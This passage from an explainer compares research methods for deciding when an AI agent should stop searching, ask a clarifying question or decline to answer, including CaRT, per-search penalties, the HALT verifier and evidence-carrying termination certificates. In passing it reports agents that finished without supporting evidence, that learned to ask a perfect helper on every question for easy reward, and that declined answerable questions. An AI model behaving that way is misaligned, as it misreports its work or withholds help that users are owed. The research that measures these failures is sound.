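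The argument applies to guessing but not to searching. A reward for honest confidence, like the one Damani and colleagues used, would also discourage confident guesses but not needless searches. *AdaSearch* (2025) reports that Search-R1, which was rewarded only for correct answers, searched on every question, including the 27.6% it could have answered from memory.

This kind of training can also reduce searching. *To Search or Not to Search* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared two sizes of Qwen2.5 before and after it. On single-fact questions, the smaller model's average rose from 1.1 searches per question to 2.0, while the larger model's fell from 1.7 to 1.0. Both became much more accurate.

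### Teaching an agent to recognise the decisive answer

A designer can instead train an agent on examples of good and bad moments to stop. CaRT, the method that Liu, Qu and colleagues developed, does this with pairs of nearly identical conversations. For medical diagnosis, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o plays both doctor and patient in conversations about 1,233 diagnosis problems. After each answer, another model attempts a diagnosis, which gives a success rate for the conversation so far.
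2. The researchers look for a breakpoint, where a single question and answer raise the success rate by at least 50 percentage points.
3. They replace that exchange with a less informative one, chosen so that the success rate is below 30%.
4. They label the original conversation "terminate" and the altered one "continue".
5. GPT-4o writes a reason for each label.
6. The researchers fine-tune a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the conversations, reasons and labels.

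In ordinary conversations, the patient has usually said more by the later exchanges, so a model could do fairly well by learning to stop once the conversation is long. Suppose a patient says in the fifth answer that the attacks start suddenly and pass within ten minutes, which points to panic attacks. In an altered version of the conversation, the fifth answer is about the patient's job. Both versions have five exchanges and the first four are identical, so the model can tell them apart only by the content of the last one.

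A comparison model, fine-tuned on the same number of ordinary examples, seems to have learned to stop based on how long the conversation had lasted. In three conversations that Liu, Qu and colleagues examined closely, it became more likely to stop as the conversation went on, whatever the patient had said. The original model rarely stopped, while a model trained on the altered pairs was most likely to stop just after the patient's decisive answers.

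Three conversations are weak evidence, but larger tests gave the same result. The researchers compared each model with a rule that stopped every conversation after that model's average number of questions, so a model could beat the rule only by choosing better moments to stop. CaRT beat the rule, while the original and comparison models did about as well as it. On 200 dermatology cases unlike those in the training data, CaRT's advantage was smaller, and the other two models did worse than the rule. Separate models asked the questions and made the diagnoses, so these differences came from the decision to stop.

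For mathematics, the researchers had a small model work on 2,000 problems and labelled points in its reasoning by whether stopping or continuing led to more right answers. Changing one step rarely altered the result, so they paired each "stop" example with a "continue" example from an earlier point in the same solution. The "continue" examples were therefore always shorter, which gives less protection against the model learning to stop based on length. On the problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, CaRT still got more answers right with less text than either the original model or a plainly fine-tuned model.

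The altered conversations accounted for most of the improvement in diagnosis. Also training the model to state its chance of a correct diagnosis did not significantly improve the full method. The written reasons had mixed effects. On 102 new conversations from matched pairs, the model trained without reasons decided correctly 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the model trained with them and 57% for the original. Liu, Qu and colleagues suspect that the model trained without reasons had overfitted to this kind of example. A simple classifier that used the models' internal activity scored 77% with the model trained on reasons and 65% with the other, but the test had only about 30 conversations, so the difference could be due to chance.

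In the medical version, the labels depend on whether a diagnosis would succeed now, not on what another question would add. A case that no question could settle is therefore still labelled "continue". Further training by reinforcement learning, which made conversations longer, had the same flaw because it penalised the model for stopping whenever the success rate was below 50%.

### Comparing each search with an immediate answer

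Zhang, Dong and colleagues trained an agent on 20,000 pairs of its own runs, each pairing a shorter run with a longer one. To build the pairs, they returned to each search in a finished run and made the agent answer instead. If it answered correctly, they treated the search as unnecessary and marked the shorter run as preferable. When the agent's final answer was wrong, they made it search further and marked the longer run as preferable.

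The gains were small but consistent across two models and three sets of questions. Accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points, and the number of searches fell by 3% to 6%. On single-fact questions, the smaller model originally averaged 2.01 searches and got 38.1% right. Training only on unnecessary searches reduced the average to 1.76 searches, with 39.2% right, while training only on wrong answers raised it to 2.22, with 38.7% right. The full method, which uses both kinds of example, had the highest accuracy, 39.4%, and averaged 1.90 searches.

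The labels are crude because a single right answer, which may have been lucky, is enough to make a search count as unnecessary. The measured rate of unnecessary search was 74% on questions that compare two things, where a guess often has an even chance of being right, and 32% on questions where each fact leads to the next. Every wrong final answer also counts as stopping too early, even if no further search would have helped.

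Tang and colleagues reduce the influence of luck by having the model attempt each question several times with search and several times without. They repeat the comparison as the model learns, because a question that needs a search early in training may not need one later. They leave a question unclassified if the attempts don't clearly favour either choice. They begin penalising searches only after training the model to reason, so that it doesn't learn to avoid searching altogether.

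### Paying for each search

Another option is to penalize searches during training so that the agent learns when one is worthwhile. In *Pay-Per-Search Models Are Abstention Models*, Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025) gave a small model a reward of 1 for a right answer, multiplied by a penalty for searching more than necessary. They defined the necessary number as the fewest searches in any successful attempt at the same question. The table shows three versions of the penalty, tested on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

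| Penalty | Reward for a right answer after one unnecessary search | Answered from memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.90 | 0.2% | 59.8% |
| Medium | 0.50 | 35.2% | 54.4% |
| Strict | 0 | 36.4% | 56.4% |

Suppose the model has a 50% chance of being right from memory and 60% after a search, and another attempt has already succeeded from memory. Under the mild penalty, searching earns 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54 on average, so the model should search. Under the medium penalty, searching earns only 0.30, so the model should answer from memory. In practice, the mild penalty led to one search on almost every question.

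Compared with the mild penalty, the strict one saved 0.36 searches per question but lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, so it is better only if avoiding a search is worth more than about a tenth as much as a right answer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, a model rewarded only for right answers made three searches per question and got 56.3% right, while even the mild penalty reduced this to 1.14 searches, with 55.4% right.

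The training also taught the model when to decline. Gul and colleagues removed the search tool and counted any attempt to search as "I don't know". On Natural Questions, the model with the strict penalty declined 85% of the questions that the original model always got wrong and 19% of those it always got right. A model trained directly to decline did so on 85% and 13% of these questions, respectively, but the researchers first had to find out which questions it could answer.

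### Stating the price in the prompt

A model trained with one penalty will probably keep its habits when the penalty changes. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by stating the penalty in the prompt. Its agent answers questions that may be ambiguous, such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. The agent can guess the intended meaning, answer for several meanings, or ask the user.

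Answers score up to 100 points for accuracy. In training, each question the model asked subtracted 0, 2 or 20 points, and each word of its answer subtracted 0.1, 0.7 or 5. For each user request and set of penalties, the researchers ran many simulated conversations and found which course of action earned the most points on average across all the possible meanings of the request. They then fine-tuned the model on good examples of that course of action. They used the average so that the model wouldn't learn to imitate lucky guesses.

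Telling the untrained model the penalty for asking a question did not work. On general-knowledge questions, it asked more often as the penalty rose, and when it was told to reason first, the penalty did not affect how often it asked. The trained model asked less often as the penalty rose, including at penalties not used in its training. On ambiguous questions, the trained model's average score after penalties was 6.6, compared with 1.3 for always answering directly and −20.1 for the untrained model that reasoned first. On questions about financial documents, it scored 54.3, compared with 45.5 for always asking.

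Some of this improvement came from better answers rather than better decisions about when to ask. On unambiguous general-knowledge questions, the trained model's accuracy score was 41, compared with 36 for the untrained model when it always answered directly. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that much of the apparent advantage of training models to decline questions likewise comes from better answers rather than better choices about which questions to decline.

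### How a wrong price teaches the wrong habit

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and the burden of a question on the user is 0.10. A question is then worth asking if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. An agent trained with a penalty of 0.02 per question will also ask questions that raise the chance by only 3 points, for a net loss of 0.07 each time. An agent trained with a penalty of 0.30 will skip a question that would raise the chance by 25 points, missing a net gain of 0.15. The first agent looks underconfident and the second looks overconfident, although both may estimate their chances of success exactly.

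A high penalty for searching can do more damage early in training, before the agent has learned to use what it finds. When Gul and colleagues applied the strict penalty from the start, their model stopped searching on HotpotQA, and its accuracy was 27% instead of 53%. They prevented this by first fine-tuning the model on 1,000 example runs, each with a random number of searches from zero to two. About a third of these runs ended in wrong answers, and the number of searches never depended on the model's knowledge, so the runs taught the model to vary how much it searched but not when to search.

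Training with a helper that is too good can also teach a model to ask for help too often. When the researchers replaced the search tool with a helper that always gave the right answer, every version of the model learned within 50 training steps to ask for help on every question. The model would have earned more reward by answering the questions it knew, but asking every time brought immediate reward and was easier to discover. Training with a simulated user who answers perfectly could have the same effect, although the agent that Berant and colleagues trained did not learn to ask every time.

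How the penalty for gathering information enters the reward also matters. Gul and colleagues multiply the reward by the penalty, so a wrong answer earns 0 whether the model searches once or five times, and the model has no incentive to abandon a hopeless search. Berant and colleagues subtract the penalty whether or not the answer is right, so every question reduces the score.

Rewarding an agent for declining to answer can make it give up too early. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and a search deducts 0.1. If searching would give the agent a 55% chance of a right answer, its expected score from searching and then answering is 0.45. If "I don't know" earns 0.5, the agent does better by declining at once. Even correctly set rewards and penalties don't ensure useful questions, because the user may not know the answer. *Asking What Matters* therefore trains a model to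 ask questions about software tasks, using one reward for seeking information that predicts success and another for asking questions that users can realistically answer.

### Checking the evidence from outside

*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) leaves the search agent unchanged and has another model decide when the agent has enough evidence. Before the search begins, a language model lists the facts that the answer depends on. For a question about where a film's director was born, the facts are who directed the film and where that person was born. After each round of searching, a small verifier model compares the new sentences with every fact on the list. The harness stops the search only when the verifier has found support for all of them.

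Roh and Han tested the method on three sets of questions that require several facts. An agent built on a 3-billion-parameter model, which used up its search budget on 78% to 88% of the questions, made 18%, 17% and 2% fewer rounds of searches. On each set, a statistical test ruled out a loss of more than 2 percentage points in accuracy. When the researchers took the lists of facts from the datasets' annotations, the reduction grew to between 20% and 45%, but on one set the test could no longer rule out such a loss. A method that searched only when the model's token probabilities were low cut searches by 79% on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by 6.3 percentage points.

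A larger agent, with 7 billion parameters, had the opposite problem. It stopped by itself on nearly every question, but on 51% to 79% of them it had not found support for every fact. On HotpotQA, the researchers restarted these runs and made the agent continue until it passed the verifier's check or the budget ran out. Accuracy on these runs rose from 16% to 32%, which is direct evidence that many had stopped too soon. Using the full budget every time gave 31%, so most of the gain came from continuing, and the verifier reduced the number of searches.

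The method depends on good lists and clear evidence. When the smaller agent searched all of Wikipedia instead of a small collection, the verifier stopped only 6.4% of HotpotQA runs, down from 67.6%, so it saved few searches. But the agent was right on 39% of the questions where the verifier stopped it, compared with 11% overall, so the verifier could still help decide which answers to trust. The verifier also makes mistakes, stopping 20% of the HotpotQA runs even when Roh and Han gave it the list of facts from a different question. The method saved time, but it processed about 5,000 to 8,500 more tokens per question than it saved.

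### Requiring proof that the work is complete

The strictest control lets an agent finish only if a program can check its evidence. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, calls this evidence-carrying termination. It uses three documents:

- a contract, written in advance, that lists what the answer must contain and which calculations are acceptable;
- a ledger that records each tool call, including what data it covered and whether it succeeded;
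- a certificate, written by the agent, that links every part of its answer to entries in the ledger and states how it calculated the result.

The program checks that the certificate covers everything in the contract and that the ledger supports it, then repeats the calculations. If the contract requires March sales and the agent has used February's, the program blocks the agent from finishing and reports why. The agent can then look up the March figures.

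Liu tested the certificate requirement on 22 synthetic data tasks, starting the agent three times per task with all the evidence and three times with only some of it. In the 66 runs that began with incomplete evidence, the agent never finished without support when it had to provide a certificate, but it did in 40 runs under an existing controller with looser criteria. A language model that reviewed the full record missed the lack of support in 18 of those 66 runs and wrongly sent the agent back to work in 21 of the 66 that began with complete evidence. Over all 132 runs, the agent finished with a supported answer in 97 with the certificate requirement and 92 with the controller.

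The certificates added about 4,700 tokens to each run, at a cost of a quarter of a cent. In a test where half the runs began incomplete, they cost less than one cent for each unsupported finish they prevented. At least on tasks like these, certificates are therefore worth using if an unsupported finish causes more than about a cent of harm.

The most serious weakness is that the program checks whether the recorded evidence supports an answer, not whether the answer is true. If the contract omits a requirement, the agent can satisfy the contract with an inadequate answer, and if the software that keeps the ledger records false data, the certificate will be based on that data. The program can repeat only certain calculations, such as totals, rankings and differences, so it could not check a written legal argument. The tests also favoured the method, because Liu designed most of the faults to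 violate rules that the program enforces.

Blocking an agent from finishing doesn't help it decide when to give up. In 35 of the 132 runs, the agent never reached a supported answer. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) argues that an agent should sometimes investigate, establish why an action would be wrong, and stop without taking it. Liu's contracts similarly let an agent stop when data is missing, by certifying that the values it needed are absent. For other tasks, the harness needs a separate rule for ending a run that can't succeed.

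### Trained and imposed rules compared

A model trained to decide when to stop adapts better to changing penalties than a rule imposed from outside, but only if the penalties vary during training and appear in the prompt. Gul and colleagues trained their models with a single penalty, and CaRT's labels include none. HALT and the certificate program require the same evidence whether a mistake would be trivial or disastrous, though a designer could require certificates only for actions that are hard to undo. A harness that accepts answers above a confidence threshold is easier to adjust, because the designer can change the threshold without retraining the model.

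Neither approach transfers reliably to new tasks. After training on HotpotQA with the strict penalty, the model from Gul and colleagues declined to answer 28% of the Natural Questions items that the original model always got right, compared with 19% after training on Natural Questions. A model trained only on questions that required two facts did badly on single-fact questions. HALT's verifier was trained only on HotpotQA and worked on two other sets of questions, but it rarely stopped searches of all of Wikipedia. That failure wastes searches but is easy to notice, while a trained agent that stops too soon on unfamiliar tasks may simply give more wrong answers. For a certificate program, someone has to write a new contract for each new kind of task.

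Imposed rules are also easier to audit. A certificate program always gives the same verdict on the same records, so an auditor can repeat every check. HALT can show which fact lacked support, although the auditor still has to trust a model's reading of the evidence. CaRT's written explanations are easy to read, but they don't prove why the model stopped. The auditor mostly has to judge a trained agent's decisions by their results.

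The rules also differ in how much they depend on the agent's own judgment. A trained agent makes the whole decision itself. Zhang and colleagues cut off a tool after the agent had judged five of its results useless, a rule that depends on the agent's judgment of each result but not on its willingness to stop. HALT replaces the agent's judgment with two other models, one to list the facts and one to check them. Under evidence-carrying termination, the agent proposes an answer with supporting evidence, but the program decides whether the agent may finish. Fixing the number of steps in advance requires no judgment during the run.
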